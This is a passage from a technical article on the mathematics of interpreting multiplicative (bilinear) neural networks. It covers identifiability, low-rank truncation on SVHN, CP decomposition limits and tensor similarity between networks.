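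Their main theorem reduces the deep case to the shallow one. A deep network is finitely identifiable if each block made of one power step and the two matrices around it is finitely identifiable. For the later blocks, one must assume no more inputs than the narrowest earlier layer provides. Kruskal's theorem then settles each block. A squaring block with n₀ inputs, n₁ hidden units and n₂ outputs is identifiable if

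$$2\ge\frac{2n_1-\min(n_1,n_2)}{\min(n_0,n_1)-1}.$$

With 256 inputs and hidden units, the right-hand side is 1.97 for ten outputs, exactly 2 for two outputs and just above 2 for one output. Identifiability does fail with one output, because a single output is a quadratic form, which one can write as a weighted sum of squares in infinitely many ways. With at least two outputs, every squaring network whose layers never get wider is finitely identifiable. A similar result holds with biases.

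Finitely many can still mean more than one. Usevich and colleagues give an example with the outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One network squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and difference of the results, and squares again. Another squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ instead, which lets it form the hidden values x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂. It squares these and obtains the second output by subtraction:

$$(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2=(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2-(2x_1x_2)^2.$$

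Every block in both networks is unique, but their first layers detect different things. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that such cases are exceptional and that almost all weights give a single network.

These results don't carry over directly to layers in which L and R differ. Such a layer can be rewritten with squares, but each hidden unit becomes two squares with opposite output weights, so the weights are far from generic. Usevich and colleagues prove that adding one hidden unit to any layer of a network creates infinitely many ways to compute each function the original network could compute. A trained network with more hidden units than its function needs therefore has no unique set of hidden units.

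### Rotations in Tucker, trees and trains

Tucker determines a subspace for each mode but not the axes inside it. One can multiply a factor matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the core. For x₁x₂, the core in the original axes and the core after a 45-degree rotation are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

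The left core shows a gate, and the right one shows two opposing squares. The network determines that the output depends on the plane spanned by x₁ and x₂, but perpendicular axes can still be rotated by any angle within that plane. The higher-order SVD does not select one pair of axes here because both singular values are ½.

In both tensor trees and tensor trains, one can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse on any bond without changing the overall tensor. At width 256, this matrix has 65,536 free entries. A single coordinate of a layer's output therefore has no fixed meaning, since an equivalent network can spread it over all 256 coordinates. The hidden units inside a layer can be rescaled or reordered but generally not mixed, because the entrywise product acts on them one by one.

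ODT removes the freedom by using the singular vectors of the whole network at each bond. This fixes each direction up to its sign unless two singular values are equal, in which case any rotation of those two directions is equally valid. In the earlier network for (x₁² + x₂²)² with hidden values x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂², both singular values are 2, so ODT could return those two quantities, suitably scaled, or any rotated pair.

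Near-ties are more likely in a trained network and cause almost as much trouble. Consider the two Gram matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.001&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0.001\\0.001&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can replace both of the corresponding directions. For example, two matrices can be nearly equal even though the eigenvectors of one lie along the axes and those of the other lie at 45 degrees to them. The plane the two directions span is much more stable if the remaining singular values are well separated from these two, so it is safer to interpret nearly tied directions as a group.

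Even well-separated singular vectors depend on how length is measured. In the network that computes x₁⁴ + 0.1x₂⁴, ODT ranks the first hidden value above the second. Measuring x₂ in units twice as large changes the coefficient from 0.1 to 1.6 and reverses the ranking, even though the network computes the same quantity. Pixels share a scale, so there is a natural choice of units, but when the inputs are of different kinds, someone has to choose the units.

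### Why a short CP decomposition may be out of reach

CP avoids rotational ambiguity, but a short CP decomposition can be hard to find. *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (2009) shows that many standard problems besides finding the CP rank are NP-hard, even for tensors of order three, the order of a single bilinear layer. Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026) explain in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* that any decomposition gives an upper bound on the rank, but proving that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one.

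NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and some cases are easy. If the vectors in two of three modes are linearly independent, standard linear algebra finds the decomposition. Blomenhofer and Lovitz report that no known algorithm runs in polynomial time across the whole range covered by Kruskal's theorem, and that whether one exists is an open question. The weights of a bilinear stack already give a CP decomposition, so a search is necessary only to find one with fewer terms.

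The second obstacle is the possible lack of a best short approximation, which x₁³x₂ illustrated earlier. For the simpler polynomial x²y, one can work out both the rank and the errors exactly. A two-layer stack can compute it with the help of the constant input, as x² times y. Its symmetric tensor has order three and two slices,

$$S_1=\tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_2=\tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

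and it is the sum of three outer products:

$$\tfrac13\,(e_x\circ e_x\circ e_y+e_x\circ e_y\circ e_x+e_y\circ e_x\circ e_x).$$

Two terms are not enough. If they were, one could write S₁ = AΔ₁Bᵀ and S₂ = AΔ₂Bᵀ with the same 2 × 2 matrices A and B and with diagonal Δ₁ and Δ₂. The matrix S₁⁻¹S₂ would then be diagonalisable. But

$$S_1^{-1}S_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are both zero although the matrix is not, so it can't be diagonalised. The CP rank is therefore 3.

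Two terms can nevertheless come as close as one likes:

$$\frac n3\left[\Big(x+\frac yn\Big)^3-x^3\right]=x^2y+\frac{xy^2}{n}+\frac{y^3}{3n^2}.$$

The table shows what happens to the two components as n grows. The error is relative to the Frobenius norm of the tensor.

| n | Weights of the two components | Angle between their directions | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.33 | 45° | 115% |
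| 10 | ±3.3 | 5.7° | 10% |
| 100 | ±33 | 0.57° | 1% |
| 1,000 | ±333 | 0.057° | 0.1% |

Every two-term approximation can be improved, so there is no best one.

De Silva and Lim show in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* that tensors commonly lack a best low-rank approximation. This happens for every order above two, for many ranks and under every norm. The order-three tensors without a best rank-2 approximation fill a region of positive volume, so a random tensor has a nonzero chance of being one. No real 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank 3 has a best rank-2 approximation. De Silva and Lim also prove that when low-rank tensors converge to a tensor of higher rank, some terms in their decompositions must grow without limit.

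Capping the weights ensures that a best approximation exists, but that approximation depends on the cap. De Silva and Lim propose accepting the limit itself as a "weak solution". In this example, the limit is x²y, which is easier to interpret than two cubes with huge weights.

Blomenhofer and Lovitz prove that if a tensor's CP decomposition satisfies Kruskal's condition, even with 2R one larger than Kruskal allowed, then tensors of lower rank cannot approximate it arbitrarily well. The three terms of x²y don't meet this condition, because e_x appears twice in every mode. The theorem guarantees only that some error remains when one uses fewer terms, not that a best approximation with fewer terms exists. Formats defined by matrix ranks avoid this problem, because matrix rank cannot rise in a limit.

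### Features that outnumber the dimensions

On a bond with 256 values, ODT finds at most 256 directions, all perpendicular. Many interpretability researchers suspect that networks use superposition, which means representing more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions and relying on only a few being active at once. If they are right, no set of perpendicular directions can match the features.

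A small example shows the problem. Suppose a bond carries three values, already orthogonalised, and the next layer has four outputs. Each output is the square of the projection onto one of these directions:

$$\tfrac1{\sqrt3}(1,1,1),\quad\tfrac1{\sqrt3}(1,-1,-1),\quad\tfrac1{\sqrt3}(-1,1,-1),\quad\tfrac1{\sqrt3}(-1,-1,1).$$

The four feature directions point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. If these outputs are the network's final outputs, the bond's Gram matrix is 4/3 times the identity. All three singular values are then equal, so ODT can return any three perpendicular axes. At most one of those axes can match a feature, because no two of the four directions are perpendicular.

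CP recovers all four features here. The Kruskal ranks are 4 for the outputs and 3 for each input mode, so the condition, 8 ≤ 4 + 3 + 3 − 2, holds with equality. The objection therefore applies to perpendicular components, not to low rank itself. Usevich and colleagues cite stronger results under which almost all squaring layers with 256 inputs and up to 32,640 hidden units are identifiable if the following layer is at least as wide. In a deep stack, however, CP has the length and approximation problems described above.

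Sparse dictionary learning, another way to find overlapping features, fits a large set of directions to recorded activations so that a few of them suffice to reconstruct each activation. The result depends on the data, and a direction that reconstructs activations well may hardly matter to later layers. Rank methods can measure how much a direction matters, which is a reason to combine the two. In an orthogonalised network, a unit direction v on bond i has squared weight vᵀG_iv in the whole network. One can therefore learn a sparse dictionary and rank its directions by this number, or learn the dictionary only within the subspace that ODT keeps. However, the squared weights of overlapping directions don't add up to the tensor's squared norm. In the tetrahedron example, the four features each have squared weight 4/3, which sums to 16/3, but the squared norm is 4.

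Sparsity can also guide the choice of axes, by favouring rotations that put many zeros in the interaction matrices. This doesn't always give a unique answer, because different forms can be equally sparse. For x₁x₂, the core for the gate and the core for the two squares both have two nonzero entries.

### Choosing by description length

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose the more general criterion of choosing the decomposition with the shortest description. Their framework separates a model's parts and their connections from the functions the parts compute. An explanation must assign each part it covers a meaning that agrees with what the part computes, up to a chosen tolerance. They prefer the shortest explanation that passes this test.

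The length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to write down the model's wiring and parts, plus the number needed to explain those parts in human terms. Rewriting a model without changing its function can reduce the first number and increase the second. Under the parsimony criterion, a rewriting that shortens the representation gives an explanation at least as concise overall exactly when it saves at least as many bits in the first number as it adds to the second.

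This follows from comparing the two totals, so the difficulty is in measuring the effort of interpretation, which depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues suggest avoiding the measurement by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures that people find easier to interpret, perhaps sparse or low-dimensional ones. If the code correctly orders models by ease of interpretation, every rewriting that shortens the representation meets the criterion. The total is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation, so reducing it does not necessarily shorten that explanation.

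The hope that compression produces readable parts rests on explanatory optimism, which is roughly the premise that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. Gauderis and colleagues call this a conjecture, and none of their proofs depends on it. If it is false for some network, that network may have a short, faithful description that nobody can understand.

Even for tiny examples, which form is shorter depends on the code. Written as a single product, x₁x₂ takes two vectors of two numbers and one weight, or five numbers in total. Written as two squares, it takes six. At eight bits per number, that is 40 bits for the product and 48 for the squares, ignoring the wiring. By the same count, (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) is shorter than x₁² − x₂², although the two squares are arguably easier to read. If the code counts only nonzero numbers, x₁x₂ takes three as a product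 and six as squares, while x₁² − x₂² takes four as squares and five as a product. Both results seem right, but they depend on the assumption that the original input axes are meaningful.

Larger decompositions can be compared by description length, using a fixed number of bits for each number they contain. For a two-layer stack of width 256, the layered form is over 200 times shorter than the full CP decomposition. Rotating a bond changes the numbers in the weight matrices but not how many there are, so all rotations have the same description length.

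Gauderis and colleagues demonstrate their measure on one invented example, a linear classifier that sorts 64 input features into two animals and two colours. Describing it as a single matrix takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into connected parts reduces this to 1,824, and removing an unneeded connection between the animal and colour parts reduces it to 1,744. The code in this example is deliberately simple and isn't designed to reflect ease of interpretation. They have not applied the method to a trained network or tested whether people understand the shorter descriptions better. They suggest tensor networks as a possible way to automate the search in future work.

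## Does a low-rank truncation preserve the network's accuracy?

Removing about 70% of the bond dimensions preserved accuracy in the only multilayer bilinear network on which researchers appear to have published this test. But the network's first two layers turned out to be almost linear, so the result is weak evidence about stacks where every layer multiplies features. The error bound for ODT limits the change in the composed tensor but doesn't guarantee accuracy, so accuracy has to be measured.

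### A three-layer network for house numbers

Dooms and colleagues trained their χ-net on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. They chose it because it is harder than MNIST, which a linear model can solve, but doesn't need the huge models that larger image datasets require. A linear model reached only 23% accuracy on SVHN.

The network has a linear embedding into 256 values, three bilinear layers with biases, and a linear unembedding that produces ten class scores. Each layer has the matrices L and R but no D, because the next layer's matrices can do the same job. Dooms and colleagues converted the images to greyscale, added Gaussian noise, and trained for 20 epochs with the AdamW optimiser, a batch size of 2,048, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0. The network reached about 85% accuracy on the test set.

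They also varied the depth and trained ReLU networks for comparison.

| Layers | Test accuracy, χ-net | Test accuracy, ReLU network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

The χ-nets score 1.5 to 2.2 points lower than the ReLU networks. Dooms and colleagues add that ReLU networks benefit from more epochs, while χ-nets sometimes do not, so longer training might widen the gap.

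Depth matters little for either kind of network. Going from one layer to three adds 1.6 points of accuracy for both, whereas replacing a linear model with a single bilinear layer adds about 61. The larger gain is likely because house numbers can be lighter or darker than their background. Reversing the contrast flips the sign of a linear stroke detector's response but doesn't change its square, which a bilinear layer can compute.

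### Accuracy and loss after truncation

Dooms and colleagues applied ODT to the trained network and removed the lowest-ranked directions. Accuracy did not fall until they had removed about 70% of the bond dimensions, and it had fallen only slightly at about 90%. If every bond loses the same share, about 77 of the 256 values on each bond remain at 70% and about 26 remain at 90%.

Part of this 70% reduction is possible in any network of this shape. The last bond feeds only ten class scores, so at most ten of its 256 directions can affect the output, whatever the weights are. The other 246 can be removed without changing the output. They make up 24% of the 1,024 dimensions across the network's four bonds, and the rest of the reduction depends on the trained weights.

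Truncation also reduces the number of stored weights by 55%, which is less than 70%. An untruncated layer has two 256 × 256 matrices, L and R, with 131,072 weights in total. With 77 values on each bond, L and R shrink to 256 × 77, but the layer now needs a 77 × 256 output matrix to combine its 256 hidden units into 77 values. The three matrices have 59,136 weights in total.

The loss rose unevenly as directions were removed, dipping at around 90% before rising sharply. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why, but they hypothesise that the network has a backbone that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations. Removing part of the tail might destabilise the network, removing all of it would help, and cutting into the backbone would then do real damage.

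Lower confidence could also explain the dip in the loss. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, but the loss penalises a wrong answer more when the network is more certain of it. Truncation can shrink the differences between the scores, which would lower an overconfident network's loss without correcting any of its answers. One could check this by fitting a single scaling factor to the scores at each level of truncation. If the dip disappeared, the spurious correlations would not be needed to explain it.

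All these truncation results come from one trained network, and Dooms and colleagues do not report how much they vary between training runs.

### What an effective dimension counts

Dooms and colleagues also report an effective dimension for each bond, which counts strong directions more than weak ones. They label it an L₂ measure but do not print a formula. The usual definition is the participation ratio. One divides each squared singular value by the sum of them all to get shares p_m, and then computes

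$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_m p_m^2}.$$

If R directions have equal shares, the result is R. If one direction has 90% and another 10%, it is 1.2.

The number of directions needed to keep the network's accuracy can be much larger than the effective dimensions below. Suppose one direction has half of the squared weight and a hundred others divide the rest equally. The effective dimension is then about 4, but keeping only the best four directions would discard 48.5% of the squared weight.

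| Bond | Carries the output of | Effective dimension, separate SVDs | Effective dimension, ODT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The separate SVDs show no clear low-rank structure, while ODT's singular values fall quickly. The difference is largest at bond 3, but the limit of ten guarantees much of it. An SVD of layer 3 alone doesn't take into account that only ten class scores follow.

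These figures compare ranks, so they don't show how much accuracy the network would keep if truncated with separate SVDs instead. According to the tutorial on the method at CompInterp (2025), the χ-net project's website, ordering directions by their importance to the whole network works much better in practice than local methods such as SVD. The tutorial gives no measurements with this claim, and its chapters on experiments are still empty.

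### Almost linear until the last layer

Most of the weight on bond 0 belongs to the constant 1 that the χ-net appends to its input, so the bond's effective dimension of 2.1 doesn't mean that the network uses only two features of an image. Dooms and colleagues found that interactions with the constant make up about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices in the first two layers. These layers therefore mostly add up values from the previous layer, which is a linear operation.

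The constant also explains why the effective dimensions are so small. A three-layer stack has eight copies of the input, and a linear term uses the image in one copy and the constant in the other seven. Averaged over the copies, the constant therefore has seven eighths of the squared weight at bond 0, even if the network uses many different patterns from the image.

The participation ratio gives an effective dimension for each of two idealised networks. The first is a linear classifier with ten perpendicular templates of equal strength. In the second, the first two layers pass on only 14 equally strong combinations of pixels, and the last layer multiplies pairs of them.

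| Network | Bond 0 | Bond 1 | Bond 2 | Bond 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained χ-net, measured | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| Linear throughout, calculated | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Linear until the last layer, calculated | 1.8 | 3.7 | 14 | 10 or less |

The network that is linear until its last layer comes close to the measured values. Each of its terms uses the image in two of the eight copies, so the constant has three quarters of the squared weight at bond 0, half at bond 1 and none at bond 2. The 14 is the approximate effective dimension that Dooms and colleagues found in all layers when they left out the constant. Bond 3 must be an exception, since its effective dimension can't exceed ten. The agreement with the measured values also suggests that they used squared singular values, because with unsquared ones the same idealised network would have effective dimensions of 7.5 and 11.2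 at the first two bonds.

Other networks could produce similar numbers, so the match does not prove that the trained network has this form. Dooms and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would set the non-constant entries of the first two layers to zero and measure the accuracy again.

The calculation also shows why a direction's share of the squared weight is a poor guide to whether the network needs it. At bond 0 of the idealised network, the constant has three quarters of the squared weight, and each of the 14 combinations of pixels has less than 2%. Keeping only the constant would remove every term, because each term uses the image in two copies, and all the scores would be zero. Dooms and colleagues plotted the tensor's norm against the number of removed dimensions and found that only a handful of dimensions contribute, but this doesn't show that the network can do without the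 rest.

Two linear layers followed by a bilinear one are equivalent to a single bilinear layer. To the extent that the χ-net has this structure, truncating it resembles truncating a one-layer model, and Pearce and colleagues had already found low-rank structure in one-layer models. One layer is also nearly enough for the task. The one-layer χ-net reached 83.8% accuracy, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues later reached 83–85% on held-out images with one bilinear layer and only about 73,000 training images.

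The three-layer network's extra 1.6 points of accuracy may come from genuine composition (products of products). Removing 70% of the dimensions evidently preserved this gain, since accuracy did not fall. The effect of removing 90% is harder to tell, because a drop of one or two points is small relative to 85% accuracy but could erase the entire gain from the two additional layers.

### How this fits with the exponential bounds

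A stack with low bond dimensions can still need many CP terms. Truncating every bond to 15 values (14 directions and the constant) would reduce the lower bound on CP terms, for almost all weights, from about 4.3 billion to 15⁴, or 50,625.

Near-linearity reduces the number of terms much further. If the first two layers were exactly linear, each class score would be a quadratic polynomial in 14 values. Such a polynomial has at most 120 terms, including the linear terms and the constant, and all ten classes can share them. The function would therefore need at most 120 products of eight linear functions, and at least six of the eight functions in each product would be the constant 1.

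A tensor train would benefit in the same way. At the cut after the third input copy, its bond dimension could in general be as large as 15 × 15 = 225. But if the first two layers are linear, then in each term at most one of the first four copies contains the image. The bond then needs only 15 values, one for each of the 14 directions that could have appeared so far and one for the case where none has.

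The trained weights do not make the first two layers exactly linear, so the exact CP rank is probably still enormous. The quality of a 120-term CP approximation would depend on the remaining 10% of the norm in those layers.

The low rank could come from the data, the training method or both. Dooms and colleagues believe the figure of 14 reflects the intrinsic dimensionality of the dataset. However, they trained with strong weight decay, which shrinks all weights and may itself favour solutions with few directions. Training networks of several widths, with and without weight decay, would help separate these causes.

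### Evidence from related networks

Some studies of related networks support the idea that the data sets the rank. They measure it by entanglement entropy, a quantity from quantum physics. Using the same shares p_m as before, the entropy across a cut is

$$S=-\sum_m p_m\ln p_m.$$

If R directions have equal shares, S is ln R, so e^S can serve as another effective dimension. *Entanglement and Tensor Networks for Supervised Image Classification* (2020) uses e^S as a lower bound on the bond dimension that a tensor network needs at that cut. It adds that when the singular values differ greatly in size, dropping the smallest may still leave an accurate approximation of the tensor.

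In *Entangled q-Convolutional Neural Nets*, Anagiannis and Cheng (2021) trained a version of the patch-multiplying network that Cohen, Sharir and Shashua analysed. It reached 97% test accuracy on MNIST and 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. The entropy between the left and right halves of the image, and between the upper and lower halves, was on the order of ln 2, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 2.

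The entropy rose during training, and networks with higher entropy tended to have lower loss. Anagiannis and Cheng conclude that the network has to learn this structure to do the task well, though it needs so little of it that the bond dimension is unlikely to limit performance. Their result makes low rank plausible in another multiplicative architecture, but it does not show how truncating the trained network to two values per cut would change accuracy.

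*Tensor network to learn the wavefunction of data* (2021) found that the average entropy of trained tensor trains hardly depended on the random seed or the bond dimension D. The largest possible entropy, 2 ln D, grows with D, so the paper attributes the observed value to the data. Tensor trains give each part of the input its own mode, while every mode of a bilinear stack receives the whole input, so these entropies can't be compared directly with the 14 directions on SVHN. But the same experiment is possible with χ-nets. If networks of width 128, 256 and 512 all had an effective dimension near 14, there would be a much stronger case that the data determines it.

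### What has not been tried

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the truncation experiment, on SVHN or any other dataset. There also appears to be no published measurement of accuracy after truncating a trained bilinear stack's composed tensor directly in CP or tensor-train form.

Tarasov and colleagues surveyed tensor methods for language models. They describe interpretability as one of the least developed areas and count only three substantive works. Later research on bilinear networks has mostly studied other questions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared whole networks, using one-layer image models and a two-layer attention-only language model, without truncating any of them. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* decomposes the activations of language models rather than the weights of a stack.

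Compression research usually works on one layer at a time. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) reviews many methods that compress a network by writing its weights as low-rank tensors. *Approximation and learning with compositional tensor trains* (2025) is closer to decomposing the composed tensor because it composes several tensor-train functions, but it also compresses them layer by layer. Accuracy after this kind of compression does not measure how well a decomposition of the composed tensor with few terms would work.

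Deeper networks would be a harder test. Dooms and colleagues trained a four-layer χ-net but report truncation only for the three-layer one. *Deep Tree Tensor Networks* (Nie, 2025) introduces an image-recognition architecture that might suit this test, since it also multiplies up to 2^L features and unfolds into a tree with shared weights.

Training very deep stacks is difficult, however. Without biases, doubling the input to a three-layer stack multiplies its output by 256. The tutorial on CompInterp warns that stacking even a few layers makes training extremely unstable, and that dividing by an average over many inputs does not solve the problem when the inputs vary too much in size. It recommends dividing each input's activations by their own length instead. But ODT requires a fixed scaling factor, so it could not exactly analyse a stack normalised this way.

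## When two weight tensors are close, do the networks behave alike?

Networks with close weight tensors can behave differently, because a small change to the composed tensor can completely change the output on some inputs. Two networks with very different tensors can also compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues proposed a measure called tensor similarity to avoid this second problem. It does so for a single bilinear layer, but the efficient version for deeper stacks doesn't.

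### From weight error to output error

Dropping the second term of the earlier network x₁⁴ + 0.1x₂⁴ causes a tensor error of about 10%. The output at x = (10, 0) stays at 10,000, but the output at x = (0, 10) falls from 1,000 to 0.

The tensor error does limit the absolute error of the output. If f and f′ are the functions with composed tensors C and C′, and n = 2^L is the number of input copies, then

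$$\lVert f(x)-f'(x)\rVert\le\lVert C-C'\rVert_F\,\lVert x\rVert^{n}.$$

If the input includes a constant 1, ‖x‖ is the length of the extended vector. At (0, 10) the right-hand side is 0.1 × 10⁴ = 1,000, so the bound holds with equality. A classifier's predicted class can't change if that class's score leads every other score by more than √2 times the right-hand side.

The bound on the change in output can be far larger than the output. For example, (x₁² + … + x₂₅₆²)² has the composed tensor δ_ij δ_lm, whose norm is 256, but its output for an input of length 1 is only 1. A 1% change in the tensor has norm 2.56. One such change subtracts 2.56(u·x)⁴ from the output, where u is a vector of length 1. At x = u, the output goes from 1 to −1.56, but for an input of length 1 in a random direction, it changes by only about 0.01% on average. A backdoor looks roughly like this, so a small weight error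 doesn't rule one out.

### Real inputs favour some directions

If x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance 1, dropping 0.1x₂⁴ from x₁⁴ + 0.1x₂⁴ causes a root-mean-square error of 9.9% in the output, almost the same as the error in the tensor. If x₂ instead has twice the standard deviation of x₁, the output error is 82%. The tensor error is the same in both cases, but the dropped term makes up more of the output when x₂ takes larger values.

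Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to have similar brightness, so images vary a lot along smooth patterns and very little along fine checkerboards. The Frobenius norm treats both kinds of pattern equally. A truncation might therefore keep a strong weight on a rare pattern and discard a weaker weight on a common one.

One partial remedy is to start the Gram recursion at the input from the matrix of average input products, with entries E[x_i x_j], instead of the identity matrix. In the example where x₂ has twice the standard deviation, this matrix is diag(1, 4). This has the same effect as measuring x₂ in units twice as large, so a truncation would now keep the x₂⁴ term first. To apply the same correction in ODT, one multiplies the embedding by the square root of this matrix before decomposing the network.

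This still treats the input copies as separate draws from the data. Dooms and colleagues mention ongoing work to include the dataset in the decomposition so that it captures input statistics.

### A network that computes zero

The opposite failure needs only two layers. Let the first layer compute y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂² and y₃ = x₁x₂, and let the second return y₁y₂ − y₃². The output is

$$x_1^2x_2^2-(x_1x_2)^2=0$$

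for every input. After symmetrising each layer, the composed tensor has the entries

$$C_{1122}=C_{2211}=\tfrac12,\qquad C_{1212}=C_{1221}=C_{2112}=C_{2121}=-\tfrac14,$$

and zeros elsewhere. The six entries all multiply x₁²x₂² and add up to zero, but the tensor has norm √¾, or about 0.87.

Adding any multiple of this network to another doesn't change what the other computes. Adding ten copies to a network that computes x₁⁴ + 0.1x₂⁴ raises the norm of the composed tensor from 1.0 to 8.7. It also misleads ODT, which now finds three directions on the middle bond, with singular values of 5.6, 5.0 and 4.5. Dropping the weakest leaves a network that computes about 3.0x₁⁴ − 4.5x₁²x₂² + 2.5x₂⁴, which is very different from the original function. Weight decay probably discourages such hidden parts, because they increase the weight norm without reducing the loss, but it doesn't rule them out.

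The same freedom appears in the study of sums of squares. *Gram Spectrahedra* (Chua, Plaumann et al., 2016) writes a polynomial of degree four as mᵀAm, where A is a symmetric matrix and m lists all products of two inputs. If the inputs are x₁ and x₂, then m is (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²). The matrix A contains the same information as a two-layer composed tensor with symmetric layers and one output. (The paper calls A a Gram matrix, in a different sense from the Gram matrices of ODT.) Two matrices A and B give the same polynomial exactly when mᵀ(A − B)m is zero for all inputs.

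How much room there is for such differences depends on the number of inputs.

| Inputs | Free entries in A | Coefficients of the polynomial | Directions that change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| 256 | 541 million | 183 million | 358 million |

For two inputs, the example above is the only zero network up to scaling. For 256 inputs, about two thirds of the directions in which the tensor could change have no effect on the function. A stack with 256 values on its middle bond can produce matrices A only up to rank 256, so its tensor can't change freely in all of these directions, but the example needs only rank 3.

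The two networks from the first section that compute (x₁² + x₂²)² differ in exactly this way. For every number c,

$$(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2=x_1^4+x_2^4+2c\,(x_1^2)(x_2^2)+(2-2c)(x_1x_2)^2.$$

Setting c = −1 gives the network with hidden values x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂², and c = 1 gives the one that adds the two squares first.

The problem would be limited if the second layer could only add squares with positive weights, because A would then have no negative eigenvalues. Chua and colleagues prove that such a matrix represents the zero polynomial only if it is zero, and that the matrices of this kind that represent a given polynomial form a bounded set. In the formula above, these are the matrices with c between −1 and 1. The composed tensors for a given function therefore couldn't be arbitrarily large. Trained networks don't have this restriction, since a classifier has to be able to lower a class's score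 as well as raise it.

Each further layer adds the same freedom. *Extreme points of Gram spectrahedra of binary forms* (2018) describes this freedom as the kernel of a multiplication map, which consists of the symmetric combinations of pairs of polynomials that cancel when multiplied out. A third layer multiplies pairs of degree-four polynomials, and combinations of those pairs can cancel too.

### Full and layerwise symmetrisation

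Full symmetrisation removes every such zero part by averaging over all orderings, which turns each of the six entries in the example into zero. Layerwise symmetrisation only swaps the two inputs of each layer. In a two-layer stack, it can exchange mode i with j, p with q, or the pair ij with the pair pq, but it cannot pair i with p. The terms (x₁²)(x₂²) and (x₁x₂)² differ only in which inputs are paired, so they still have different tensors after layerwise symmetrisation.

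| Layers | Input copies | All orderings | Orderings that layer swaps reach | Ways to arrange the copies in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 315 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 32,768 | 6.4 × 10⁸ |

The last column is the number of orderings divided by the number that layer swaps can reach. The two kinds of symmetrisation are the same only when there is one layer.

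### What a similarity of 1 guarantees

Tensor similarity extends cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, to composed tensors. For tensors A and B, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{sim}_M(A,B)=\frac{\langle A,MB\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert_M\,\lVert B\rVert_M},\qquad \lVert A\rVert_M^2=\langle A,MA\rangle.$$

The similarity between two weight tensors lies between −1 and 1, and the metric M determines which differences between them count. If M is the identity, the similarity is the ordinary cosine of the two tensors' entries, treated as lists.

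The paper's central guarantee is that the similarity equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. The proof takes M to be full symmetrisation and has two steps, both correct. First, under this choice, each polynomial has exactly one symmetric tensor. Second, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, two tensors have a cosine of 1 only if one is a positive multiple of the other.

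The efficient recursion, however, symmetrises layer by layer. A layerwise similarity of 1 still guarantees that the two tensors are proportional, and so are the functions. But the converse fails for stacks of two or more layers. The two networks for (x₁² + x₂²)² compute the same function, yet their layerwise similarity is 0. The similarity can even be negative. Adding ten copies of the zero network to x₁⁴ + 0.1x₂⁴, and subtracting ten copies from a second version of the same network, gives two networks that agree on every input but have a layerwise similarity of (1.01 − 75)/(1.01 + 75), or about −0.97.

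In an appendix, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they use only the orderings compatible with the tree. They add that layerwise symmetrisation allows principled comparison between networks with the same tree, and they treat the symmetrised tensors as corresponding one-to-one with polynomials. The counterexamples all have two layers and the same tree, so this correspondence doesn't hold for stacks.

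For two layers, comparing the fully symmetrised tensors is feasible. There are three ways to pair four inputs, and the recursion covers one of them. The other two contribute equal amounts, and computing them from the hidden units takes on the order of r⁴ multiplications per output, or a few billion at r = 256. In the example with (x₁² + x₂²)², the recursion's pairing gives an inner product of 0 and each of the others gives 4. The average is 8/3, which is also the squared norm of each fully symmetrised tensor, so the similarity is 1. With three layers, the average runs over 315 trees, most of which don't follow the network's structure.

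We can test whether two functions are exactly proportional much more simply than with tensor similarity, by running both networks on two random inputs and checking whether all the outputs have the same ratio. Apart from rounding errors, this test gives the right answer with probability 1. Tensor similarity must therefore be useful for its values below 1, which depend on the metric.

### The Gaussian metric

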